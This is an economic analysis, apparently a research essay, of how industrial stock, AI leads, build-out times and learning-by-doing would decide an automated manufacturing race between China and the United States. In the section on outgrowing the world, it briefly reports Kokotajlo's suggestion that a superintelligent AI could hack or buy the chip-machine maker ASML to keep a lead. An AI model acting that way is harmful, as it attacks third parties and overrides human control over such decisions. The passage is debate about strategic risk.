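China overtaking the United States is the clearest modern case of a smaller manufacturer passing a larger one. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) publishes official estimates of each country's share of world manufacturing value added, and Scoop's *China* (2010) reported UNIDO's announcement that China had passed Japan to take second place. The table combines those figures with shares from ITIF, Cargoson and Voronoi for other dates. The series don't use identical methods, so small differences between them mean little.

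| Date | Source | China's share | American share | American stock of output relative to China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | ITIF, from UNIDO | 6% | 25% | 4.2 |
| 2005 | Cargoson | 9.5% | 21.8% | 2.3 |
| Announced March 2010 | Scoop, from UNIDO | 15.6% | 19% | 1.2 |
| 2023 | Voronoi, from UN Statistics Division | 29% | about 17% | 0.6 |

An analyst in 2005 with only the first two rows could have estimated when China would overtake the United States. If the first row refers to 2000, the American lead fell from 4.2 to 2.3 in five years, which implies a growth gap of 0.118 a year. The formula then predicts that China would overtake after ln(2.3) ÷ 0.118, or about seven years, in 2012. If the first row refers to 2002, the gap is larger and the predicted date is 2009. According to the United Nations data in Voronoi, China overtook in 2010.

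That is a decent result, but the formula does badly over a longer period. China needed a growth gap of 0.167 per year to erase America's 2.3-fold lead between 2005 and 2010. If that gap had continued, China would have had ten times America's manufacturing output by 2024. It actually had 1.6 times as much, because the gap averaged only 0.034 per year after 2010.

A rising yuan and an American recession caused some of the earlier gap, so the gap overstates the difference in physical growth. But Chinese growth also slowed, from 6.2% in 2018 to 5.5% in 2019 according to UNIDO's *Global manufacturing slowdown poses serious challenges to achieving Sustainable Development Goal 9* (2020), which fits Roser's point about catching up. Exaggerated Chinese statistics are unlikely to explain the overtaking, since China's lead is larger in electricity and steel than in value added.

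Average growth rates for 2005 to 2024 would also give the wrong date. With rates of 0.097 for China and 0.029 for the United States, the formula gives 2017 as the year China overtakes, seven years later than it actually did. A forecast for an automated race therefore needs growth rates for the years before one economy overtakes the other, when both will still be changing their mix of industries.

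### Do large stock and fast growth go together?

If countries with more industrial stock also tended to grow faster, a smaller rival would never overtake the leader. China seems to have both more stock and faster growth at the moment. Al Majalla's *US industrial growth outpaced by China* reports that Chinese industrial activity rose by 37% from the beginning of 2019 to the end of 2024, about 5% a year, from a base already larger than America's. China also builds factories faster, and its methods may need less capital.

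There is little sign of a general rule, however. Size alone has no effect on the growth rate in Binder's basic model, and his cross-country figures show no advantage for large economies. The five largest of the 16 (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Italy) have an average maximum rate of 0.51, compared with 0.56 for the other eleven. Germany, the largest manufacturer in Europe, has the lowest rate. In the history of catch-up growth, countries with little capital have usually grown fastest.

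SemiAnalysis claims that each robot makes the next one cheaper. That would help a larger industrial base grow faster, but only if the savings stayed inside the leading country. Without such a link, China's advantages in both size and growth come from its own circumstances, and a policy change on either side could remove the growth advantage.

If China starts with a threefold lead, the United States would have to grow 0.22 a year faster to overtake it within five years. If China grew at 0.59, the United States would need to grow at 0.81, or about 37% faster. Running plants non-stop could open a gap that large, as could reinvesting nearly everything while China reinvested about 70%, but only if China didn't do the same. The other way to open a gap is to slow China down. Davidson thinks that if one side outgrows the other, the most likely cause is the United States and its allies extending their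 export controls on AI chips. That would work only as long as China couldn't make enough chips of its own.

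## How much does starting earlier count?

If automated production doubles every year, starting a year before a rival doubles output relative to the rival's, while starting three months before multiplies it by only 1.2. The best public American AI model was roughly three months ahead of the best Chinese one in December 2026. A lead that short would cancel China's threefold advantage in industrial stock only if production doubled in under two months. Even with that lead, the United States might not start production first, because new factories take longer to build there.

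### Converting months into output

Binder's fourfold gain from a two-year head start applies only if the economy doubles every year. The table gives the gain, 2^(d/T), for other leads (d) and doubling times (T). Its last column, found by rearranging the break-even formula, gives the longest doubling time at which each lead cancels a threefold advantage in initial stock.

| Lead in starting production | Gain if T = 1 month | Gain if T = 6 months | Gain if T = 1 year | Gain if T = 2 years | Cancels a threefold stock if T is under |
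|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.9 months |
| 7 months | 128 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.4 months |
| 1 year | 4,096 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 7.6 months |
| 2 years | 17 million | 16 | 4 | 2 | 15 months |

(The 17 million is arithmetic, not a forecast.)

The best-supported doubling times are one to two years, and at those speeds a three-month lead adds between 9% and 19% to output. A one-year lead would make up for a rival's threefold advantage in initial industrial stock only with factories redesigned for robots, which Binder thinks could double in 4 to 8 months. A two-year lead would be enough with the doubling time of 9 to 14 months estimated for present methods, but not in an all-electric economy, where doubling takes 19 to 21 months.

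### How far ahead are American models?

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major model that anyone can download, Raschka looked up when a public proprietary model first matched its score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, that put it 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic.

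When Kimi came out on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It then grew by a day every day because no better Chinese model followed. If production doubles every year, the choice between 64 and 93 days hardly matters, because production grows by a factor of 1.13 in 64 days and 1.19 in 93 days. If production doubles every month, the factors are about 4 and 8.

Other measurements give longer leads. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

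A model's ranking can depend heavily on the choice of test. According to Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, Kimi fell from fourth in the world to twelfth when Artificial Analysis revised its main index in October to include more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. Kimi scored 47 points on the new version, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Qi suspects that the new tests exposed weaknesses the old ones had missed.

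Running a steelworks for months probably resembles a long engineering project more than an exam question, so three months may well be too short an estimate for an industrial race. Seven months seems a fairer guess. If production doubled every year and American production also started seven months earlier, China's threefold advantage would shrink to twofold.

The gap also depends on what the leader does. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, spying, and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). If American companies slowed down, this source of progress would slow too, and China might take longer to catch up than the current gap in months suggests. Blocking distillation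 could also widen the gap, and Qi reports that American companies are now trying to do that. But a lead of a few months today is weak evidence of how large the lead will be when AI can run a mine or a foundry.

### From AI to working factories

A country that has capable AI still has to build robots and factories and get permission to use them. The lead in production is therefore:

lead in AI + the rival's build-out time − the leader's build-out time

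Here the build-out time is how long a country takes to get from capable AI to compounding production. Denain and Rivière give construction times for robot factories of six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. With those times, if the United States had a three-month lead in AI and both countries started to build only when their AI was ready, China would begin production 12 to 15 months before the United States. If production doubled every year, China's threefold advantage would become six- or sevenfold.

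Converting old car plants would mostly solve this problem. Conversion takes six to ten months, so America's production lead would be between minus one and six months. Companies could also build early, but they would have to pay for factories whose robots didn't yet work. Building early is easier to justify in a country that can use the building for something else in the meantime.

In a race, only the difference between two countries' delays in putting AGI to work matters. If automated production doubles every year, a country that takes three years longer than its rival loses a factor of eight. Binder thinks a few years of delay is "a rounding error", given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable for someone trying to guess the decade.

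Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or railways, especially in software. A new worker can start as soon as there is a job to do, while a car needs roads and fuel stations. The comparison is less convincing for robots, which must first be manufactured.

In the meantime, the rival may get the AI too. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges people who want to beat China to AGI to explain what they would do with a lead of a year or two. Demonstrating the technology would prove to every other government that it is possible and push them to race for their own. The essay considers uses for the lead such as hacking Chinese AI programmes, lobbying the United Nations for a ban, or licensing the AI to China. The default is to do nothing and enjoy economic growth of 10% or more until the rival's AGI arrives.

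An industrial build-out is a better use of the year than that, but it would add little capacity by the end. In the transition model, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years even if plants run around the clock, so output would probably be less than a third higher after one year. A one-year lead produces the full factor of two only later, once both economies are growing quickly. A leader who hoped to frighten a rival into giving up before it had AGI would therefore have to rely on the prospect of future factories.

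### Would the leader's AI stay at home?

AI that can do the work of engineers and managers is most valuable where there are machines and workers for it to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson therefore expects American AI companies to sell their services abroad. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would build the next generation there, so the new industry would stay spread across the world. Davidson concludes that most manufacturing after AGI would happen outside the United States, even if America had a big lead in AI.

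Who profited would depend on how much AI companies competed. A single American company could charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed for German customers, the factory owners might keep most of the gains instead. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could use their profits to buy factories around the world. But a factory's location matters regardless of who owns it, because the local government can tax it and could take it over in a war.

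This argument applies better to Germany than to China. The US government could ban American companies from selling AI services to a rival, and it already restricts exports of AI chips. Davidson points out that a general ban on foreign sales would cost American companies most of their revenue and send customers to Chinese competitors. A ban aimed only at China would cost less, but it would also be less effective because China's own models are only months behind.

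Keeping new techniques secret would be harder still. Davidson gives some examples from AI itself:

- DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them.
- OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph of how performance rose with computing time, and this alone made similar systems much easier to build.
- Customers who pay to use a model can train their own on its answers.

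Physical products are worse in this respect, because a rival can buy a robot and take it apart. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that American firms badly wanted to make. The country would be making itself poorer to gain a larger share of world output. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power, or an alliance of democracies trying to outgrow authoritarian states, might do that, but he doesn't expect it by default.

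Cutting off trade could also use up the lead it was meant to protect. No country makes everything its industry needs, and the United States would have to rediscover how to make many of the parts and machines it now imports. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves their relative positions unchanged. But if only the leader's output fell that much, it would lose 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if output doubles every year. Davidson considers a gradual separation more plausible, because output would then grow more slowly for a while instead of collapsing.

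### Could a small country outgrow the world?

Daniel Kokotajlo was the commenter who told Davidson that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else. He had already argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one AI project could come to dominate the world even if AI improved gradually.

Kokotajlo's main reply to Davidson is about the speed of copying. Suppose a rival's engineers need two years to buy a new machine, work out how it was made and produce their own. If the economy doubles every 30 years, the leader grows by about 5% in that time. If it doubles every year, the leader quadruples, and the copy is probably out of date by the time it is ready. Kokotajlo expects human engineers to be about as slow as ever, however fast the leader's AI can invent things.

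Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying, when a copier starts with more clues. Davidson and Kokotajlo had been imagining different rivals. Davidson meant a Germany that could use AI nearly as good as the leader's, and Kokotajlo agreed that such a country could copy at close to the leader's speed. Kokotajlo meant a rival with only human engineers, or with AI six months out of date.

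How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Davidson estimated that if AI were rapidly improving itself, the lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying could then be too slow to help. If AI were improving at a more ordinary rate, the laggard's AI would be good enough for most reverse engineering.

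They also disagreed about secrecy. Kokotajlo thinks that when AIs do all the research, few people will know anything worth stealing, so spying will become much harder. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (the initials stand for "decisive strategic advantage") argues that spies in the Industrial Revolution had a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it, whereas a single company could hoard its discoveries for the few months or years that an AI race might last. The review also says that a company that doesn't sell its inventions earns less and may lose to one that does. Davidson thinks spying accounts for only a small part of how technology spreads, compared with selling products and publishing results.

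**Required doubling time** Shares of world manufacturing output give a rough idea of what a six-month lead could achieve. The table assumes that the leader starts six months before everyone else and that the others don't grow during that time.

| Leader | Share of world manufacturing | Doublings needed to match the rest combined | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 35% | 0.9 | Under 6.7 months |
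| United States | 12% | 2.9 | Under 2.1 months |
| A small industrial country | 1% | 6.6 | Under 4 weeks |

China's case falls within Binder's range for redesigned factories, although the slow first doubling would make it much harder in practice. The small country's case is far outside that range. Ordinary factories with robot workers won't double in four weeks, so a small leading country would need new technology as well as cheap labour.

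Kokotajlo expects new technology, and he doesn't think the leader would have to rely on numbers alone. He gives a probability of more than 5%, but less than 50%, that an army of superintelligent AIs could design and build something like nanobots (microscopic machines) in less than three months. If progress were 100 times as fast as normal, six months would bring 50 years of advances in military technology, and he believes that a gap of 20 to 40 years has been enough for a small country to beat a large one. But weapons development, including testing and manufacture, would also have to speed up 100-fold. The argument also then depends on the quality of weapons rather than on industrial growth, and doubling times are much less informative about quality.

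His example was Israel. He first gave it 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, then realised that the United States would probably catch up quickly with so many more chips. In the end he simply assumed the six-month lead. A small country can have an early lead, but a larger country usually has more of what is needed to keep one.

**The need for other companies.** Davidson's other objection is that a leader in a hurry would need machines and expertise from existing firms. The chip-machine maker ASML, for instance, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-placed AI company. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, or pay its suppliers to build the machines for someone else. Davidson pointed out that such firms already guard against hacking by keeping secrets on computers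 with no internet connection and in people's heads. He also thought starting again with ASML's suppliers would take many months, since its factories took those suppliers years of work. Both agreed ASML was an unusually hard case, though Davidson expected weaker monopolies in many other parts of the chip supply chain. A delay of several months could use up all of a six-month lead.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that tries to outgrow the rest of the world. In the Forethought essay, Davidson generously assumes the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world in time. At one doubling a year, it would need more than eight and a half years.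 Davidson would bet against monthly doubling soon after AGI, although he later added that it becomes more plausible if AI has first rapidly improved itself.

### A fixed lag and a widening gap

Even if every country eventually adopts the same technology, late adopters can fall further behind when growth speeds up. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) explains this with two cyclists riding thirty seconds apart. On a flat road at 36 km/h, they are 300 metres apart. When both are going downhill at 72 km/h, the same thirty-second gap is 600 metres.

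The economic model works in the same way. Machines do a share f of all tasks and people do the rest, so output is:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

As f rises, capital does more of the work and the economy can grow faster. In rich countries, f rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Poorer countries follow the same path several years later.

That delay depends on when machines become cheaper than people. It equals the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the poorer country's cost disadvantage. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour there, and their cost halves every three years, the delay is 3 × 3.3, or about ten years. This is the break-even formula applied to how long falling costs take to cancel a price disadvantage. Wages make a big difference because a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves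 money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000.

The central case assumes that developing countries lag by ten years, and that rich countries take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18% a year. After 25 years, average incomes in developing countries are about a fifth of what they would have been without the lag. If two countries follow the same path ten years apart, the one ahead is about 1.2 times as rich when incomes grow by 2% a year, and 5.2 times as rich when they grow by 18%.

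Those assumptions are cautious for an industrial explosion. At 18% a year, an economy takes more than four years to double. If it doubled every year, a ten-year lag would leave one country's economy about a thousand times larger than the other's. Once both countries grow at the same rate, that ratio stays constant. Coefficient Giving describes this lasting gap as one of four possible futures. In another, poor countries catch up, though this would probably require growth to depend on ideas that anyone can copy rather than on expensive machines.

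The ten-year lag is a guess based on earlier technologies. The economists Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that the delay before a technology first arrives has been getting shorter. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones. But the gap in how much countries use a technology once it arrives has been widening, which suggests that poor countries may be slow to use robots widely. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, thought even ten years was too optimistic, because many countries never finished adopting electricity. AI could shorten the lag by doing the work of missing engineers, and strict regulation in rich countries could shorten it by slowing those countries down.

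The model treats China as one of the leaders, so its ten years is not an estimate of how far China would lag behind America. It does suggest that lags depend partly on what a country has already built. China already has many robots making cars, and an AI-powered robot can take the place of one of them on the line. Zambia has no car factories and would have to build everything around the robot first. Davidson's German example works for the same reason. An existing manufacturing base therefore gives a country a larger starting stock and also shortens the wait between getting the AI and using it. For a country with as many factories as China, that shorter wait could matter more than the few months by which its AI models are behind.

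## What if growth speeds up as production expands?

If a country's growth speeds up as it builds more, and rivals can't use what it learns, a threefold lead in industrial stock widens. At a moderate rate of learning, the lead grows to about 14-fold by the time the larger country has doubled its stock five times. This is the strongest argument that starting size is decisive. The argument fails if the learning spreads to rivals, because both countries then speed up together and the lead stays threefold.

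### Learning by doing

People usually get better at making a product as they make more of it, so its cost falls. Economists call this learning by doing. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning that cumulative production (everything made so far) measures experience, which leads to improvements that cut costs. Ford's Model T fits this pattern quite well.

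The standard formula is Wright's law, named after an engineer who noticed the pattern in aircraft manufacturing in 1936:

cost ∝ (cumulative production)^(−α)

Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls the learning rate. If α is one-third, the learning rate is 21%, and three doublings halve the cost.

In an automated economy, cheaper capital means faster growth. Suppose a factory's yearly output pays for one new factory. If the price of a factory then halves, the same output pays for two, and the growth rate doubles. Growth is superexponential when its rate rises as the economy gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

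Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that world economic growth has roughly followed this pattern over the past 10,000 years. Higher output led to more workers, more capital and better technology, which raised output again. The loop weakened once richer families began to have fewer children, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. Robots could restore the loop, since an economy could once more turn output into workers. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically, and that automating research as well would speed up the change.

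The estimate that an automated economy would double about once a year leaves out better technology and economies of scale. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones.

### How quickly would robots get cheaper?

In Forethought's note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how robot costs fall as production grows, so they collected estimates for other industries. The table shows how many doublings of production it took to halve costs, and the fall in cost this implies for a single doubling.

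| Sector | Doublings to halve the cost | Cost reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They treat chips as an outlier. ARK Invest doesn't publish its raw data. The rows for chips, agriculture and the whole economy count research spending instead of units produced, so they apply to robots only if research doubles whenever the number of robots does.

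Some savings attributed to experience may also have come anyway. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) points out that cumulative production usually follows a smooth exponential. A cost that falls with experience then looks almost the same as one that falls with time. If the cause is general scientific progress, building more factories won't make costs fall faster.

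Even free robots and computing would raise Binder's round-the-clock growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85, so the rest of the capital has to get cheaper too for growth to speed up much. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they leave out factories and infrastructure, which could hold growth back if their costs fell more slowly. Energy, the slowest part of the economy to expand, also has one of the lower learning rates in the table.

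The American record is also discouraging. The maximum growth rate in part three of *The AI Industrial Explosion* more than halved over seven decades, despite the added experience, because manufacturers concentrated on saving labour. Engineers with cheap robot labour would have good reason to save capital instead, but no past example shows how fast they could do it.

For a whole economy, then, three to five doublings seems a better guess than one.

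### A growth rate that depends on size

A simple model makes the growth rate proportional to a power of the stock, S:

growth rate = k × S^φ

Here k sets the overall speed, and φ measures how strongly growth responds to size. If costs halve after n doublings, φ is 1/n, so φ falls from 1 to 0.2 as n rises from 1 to 5. The model uses stock instead of cumulative production, which is reasonable because the two grow at about the same rate when production grows exponentially.

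Suppose China has three units of stock, the United States has one, and neither learns from the other. China's growth rate is then 3^φ times America's from the first day, which is 25% higher if φ is 0.2 and 200% higher if φ is 1.

Stock after t years follows from:

S^(−φ) = S0^(−φ) − φkt

where S0 is the starting stock. Each doubling takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before it, or about 21% less time if φ is one-third. In every row of the table, the larger country starts with three times the stock and a growth rate of 0.6 a year.

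| φ | Larger country's growth advantage at the start | Lead after its third doubling | Lead after its fifth doubling | Years until its fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no learning) | None | 3 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.33 | 44% | 6.7 | 14 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 9.4 | 26 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 200% | 17 | 65 | 1.6 |

The smaller country could still catch up if it had a large enough advantage unrelated to size. If φ is one-third, that advantage must raise its growth rate by at least 44%. Reinvesting everything while the larger country reinvests half would be enough, because that doubles the growth rate.

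Learning also lets the larger country start later without losing its lead. If its stock stays constant while it waits, the break-even delay is:

d = (R^φ − 1) ÷ (φ × g)

where R is the head-start ratio and g is the growth rate at which the larger country will start. For a threefold lead and a g of 0.6, the delay is 22 months without learning, 27 months if φ is one-third and 40 months if φ is 1.

However, a country that misses this deadline falls further behind than it would without learning. Without learning, a rival that is 10% ahead when both countries are growing stays 10% ahead, but if φ is 1, that lead becomes fourfold after five doublings. Private learning therefore favours whichever country is larger once both are growing, which may not be the one that was larger before then.

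### The hyperbolic case

When φ is 1, the model becomes the hyperbolic equation that Davidson uses in the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world:

Y = Y0 ÷ (1 − kY0t)

Y is output and Y0 is its starting level. Suppose k is 0.2, and the larger country starts with three units of output and the smaller with one. Their initial growth rates, kY0, are then 0.6 and 0.2 a year.

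| Months | Smaller country's output | Larger country's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.11 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 15 | 1.33 | 12 | 9.0 |
| 18 | 1.43 | 30 | 21 |
| 19 | 1.46 | 60 | 41 |

After 20 months, 1 − kY0t reaches zero for the larger country, so its output under the formula becomes infinite. The smaller country has 1.5 units at that point, and its output would become infinite 40 months later.

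Real output can't become infinite, and forecasts of infinite growth have failed before. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes a 1960 forecast that the human population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 instead. Davidson and Hadshar also get an implausible result when they extend their learning curves as far as the Earth's energy supply allows, with the number of robots doubling in less than a second in their most aggressive case. They suggest a minimum doubling time of days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply. In part four of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy needed to copy itself and puts the shortest doubling time at between ten days and a month.

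The smaller country would keep falling further behind even if growth had a speed limit. If nothing could double in less than a month, the larger country in the table would reach that limit after about 19 months, when it was nearly 30 times as large. The smaller country would take more than three years longer to reach the same speed, and the larger one would double every month in the meantime.

### Could the largest economy outgrow all the others?

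Davidson argues that superexponential growth could eventually let the largest economy produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. A footnote to the Forethought essay gives an example in which one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both follow the same accelerating path. At today's growth rate of 3%, the larger economy is 14 years ahead, and this lead stays the same as growth speeds up. If both economies later double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the larger one is 128 times the size of the other.

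This works only if a country's growth depends on nothing but its own size. Britain's growth also depends on the modern machines its factories buy and the methods they adopt from elsewhere. Otherwise Britain, with an eighth of America's output, would be about 70 years behind, using the American technology of the 1950s.

The first objection Davidson considers is trade. If two countries trade extensively, each can use what the other makes, so growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world GDP, so if the other countries trade with each other, they form an economy three times as large and the United States falls behind.

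America couldn't easily avoid this by bargaining. If it refused to trade, its share would shrink towards zero, so the others would have little reason to accept terms that raised its share. Davidson thinks a more natural deal would divide the gains from trade so that shares stayed constant. He notes that a century of trade hasn't given America a majority of world output.

The threshold for outgrowing the world is therefore half of world output. A country or bloc above it can stop trading with everyone else and still grow faster than they do. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly cross that threshold, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If America's output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would have about 73% of the total. The same rise would give China, which starts with around 20%, two-thirds.

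But Britain's rise took four centuries, and its rivals were more than a few months behind. To raise its share of world output from a quarter to half, America has to triple its output relative to everyone else's. If output doubles every year, that takes a 19-month head start on the rest of the world. A seven-month head start would raise its share only to a third.

### Allies count towards the growth rate

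A country can cross the threshold more easily by forming alliances. Davidson points out that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP. Manufacturing is a better guide to an industrial race, though, and America's position is weaker by that measure. America has 12% of the world's manufacturing and China has 35%, so America would need partners with another 23% to match China. To reach half, America would need partners with 38%, while China would need partners with 15%.

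If size raises the growth rate, each partner that joins a bloc makes it grow faster as well as making it larger. This gives smaller industrial countries some bargaining power. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to use that power while America needs their help to beat China. Otherwise, Davidson expects America to leave them far behind if it develops superintelligence.

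A bloc with a bare majority of world output would take a long time to pull far ahead. Suppose one bloc has 51% and the other 49%. After the larger bloc's output has doubled five times, it is 2.3 times the size of the other if φ is 1, but only 13% larger if φ is one-third. If the competition lasts a few doublings, a clear majority matters much more than having just over half.

The members might also hesitate because some of them could later be outgrown in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson doubts this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent part of it from breaking away.

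Breaking off trade would also reduce a bloc's output at first, because no bloc makes everything it needs. Davidson replies that a majority bloc could threaten to leave in order to negotiate a trade deal that avoided this loss but preserved its lead. The threat is weaker if the break would hurt the bloc more than its rivals. If a bloc with 60% of world output lost more than a third of its output while the others lost nothing, it would produce less than the others combined.

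### When does a lead sustain itself?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, gives a more general test. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that feeds on itself until no realistic policy would let the follower restore the balance in time to matter. The report models the gap between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI (x) and in how widely they use it (z), both as logarithms. Without hardware shortages or outside advantages, the gaps change according to:

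x′ = −ax + βz

z′ = ρx − bz

Here a is the speed at which the follower catches up in quality, and b is the speed at which it catches up in use. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely, and ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use. If a and b are positive, the gaps widen when β × ρ is greater than a × b. For example, if a and b are both 0.2 a year, a × b is 0.04. The gaps then close if β and ρ are each 0.1, which gives a product of 0.01, but widen if they are each 0.3, which gives 0.09.

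This supports part of the case for starting size, because a lead can become permanent if learning outpaces copying, even when technology spreads. Sytsma also finds that hardware shortages don't necessarily help the follower. A richer leader can buy more hardware, which allows wider use, more learning and still higher income.

Sytsma then ran thousands of 20-year simulations with widely varying assumptions. The lead faded in only about a fifth of them, but most of the support this gives comes from how Sytsma chose the assumptions. A negative *a* means that better AI speeds up its own improvement, which always widens the gap in the model. Sytsma drew values of *a* evenly from −0.5 to 0.3, so the gap was bound to widen in about five-eighths of the runs, whatever the other values were. Sytsma acknowledges that the ranges for β and ρ have no empirical basis. The model also leaves out trade in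 goods.

Sytsma's results link the largest income gaps more to self-improving AI than to factories. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 2,024 runs, and 96% of these included self-improving AI. The loop between income and hardware, which most resembles an advantage in industrial stock, accounted for 80 runs. It generally took longer and was easier to interrupt. Sytsma tested a medium-strength package of export controls and hardware limits that began once the leader was five times as rich. The package prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the runs with it.

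A longer initial advantage made the final gaps larger but hardly changed how often the lead faded. The gap reached a hundredfold in roughly 40 to 45% of runs when the advantage lasted three months, and in about 60% when it lasted two years.

### Does learning stay at home?

If learning is fully shared, every country benefits from the experience of every factory in the world. The growth rate then depends on the combined stock of both countries:

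growth rate of each country = k × (S1 + S2)^φ

If the two countries share all their experience, their growth rates rise equally, so a threefold lead stays threefold. If they share only part of it, the larger country's lead grows, but more slowly than with no sharing. For example, if half of each country's experience reaches the other, a country with three units of stock has 3.5 units of experience, and a country with one unit has 2.5. The table shows how much faster the larger country grows at the start.

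| Share of experience that reaches the other country | Growth advantage if φ = 0.2 | If φ = 0.33 | If φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 44% | 200% |
| Half | 7% | 12% | 40% |
| Nine-tenths | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning seems to have spread widely between countries so far. If φ were one-third and each country kept all its learning to itself, an economy ten times the size of another would grow more than twice as fast. Binder's comparison of rich countries shows no such difference.

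Faster growth could change this even if techniques spread as quickly as before. Suppose a follower always has the experience that the leader had two years earlier, and φ is one-third. The leader grows less than 2% faster than the follower if production doubles every 30 years, but 59% faster if it doubles every year. That is a bigger advantage than the leader would get from having three times the follower's stock if they shared no learning. The same delay that matters little today could therefore make learning practically private in an industrial explosion, unless AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up production.

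Some kinds of learning would be easier to protect than others. A rival couldn't learn to run a factory by taking apart a robot made there. China would gain more of this experience because it has more factories. But if the know-how ended up in the software that ran the plants, a rival might be able to steal decades of experience quickly.

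## What if growth stops after a few doublings?

An early stop to growth favours the country with the larger industrial stock, because a faster-growing rival has less time to catch up. If two countries can double their combined stock only five times, the rival has to grow 36% faster to make up a threefold deficit. If they can double it ten times, 17% is enough. The Earth probably has room for five to ten doublings, depending on how much land people will cover with solar panels and how much warming they will accept. A war or a treaty could end the race much sooner.

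### How many doublings does the Earth have room for?

Shulman's figures in the 80,000 Hours interview give a quick estimate of how many times energy use could double. People use very roughly 10 trillion watts (TW), and about 200,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would multiply energy use by 1,000 or 2,000, which is about 10 or 11 doublings. Shulman's figure for present use is rounded, and Binder's figure of 18 TW allows only 9 or 10.

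In part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with panels about 25% efficient would supply 6,000 TW, enough for 8.4 doublings. Capturing a tenth of all sunlight with the same panels would require covering the oceans too. Panels on a tenth of the land, an area about one and a half times the size of the United States, would allow 5.1 doublings. The actual room for growth is a little larger, because a unit of electricity does more work than the same energy in fuel.

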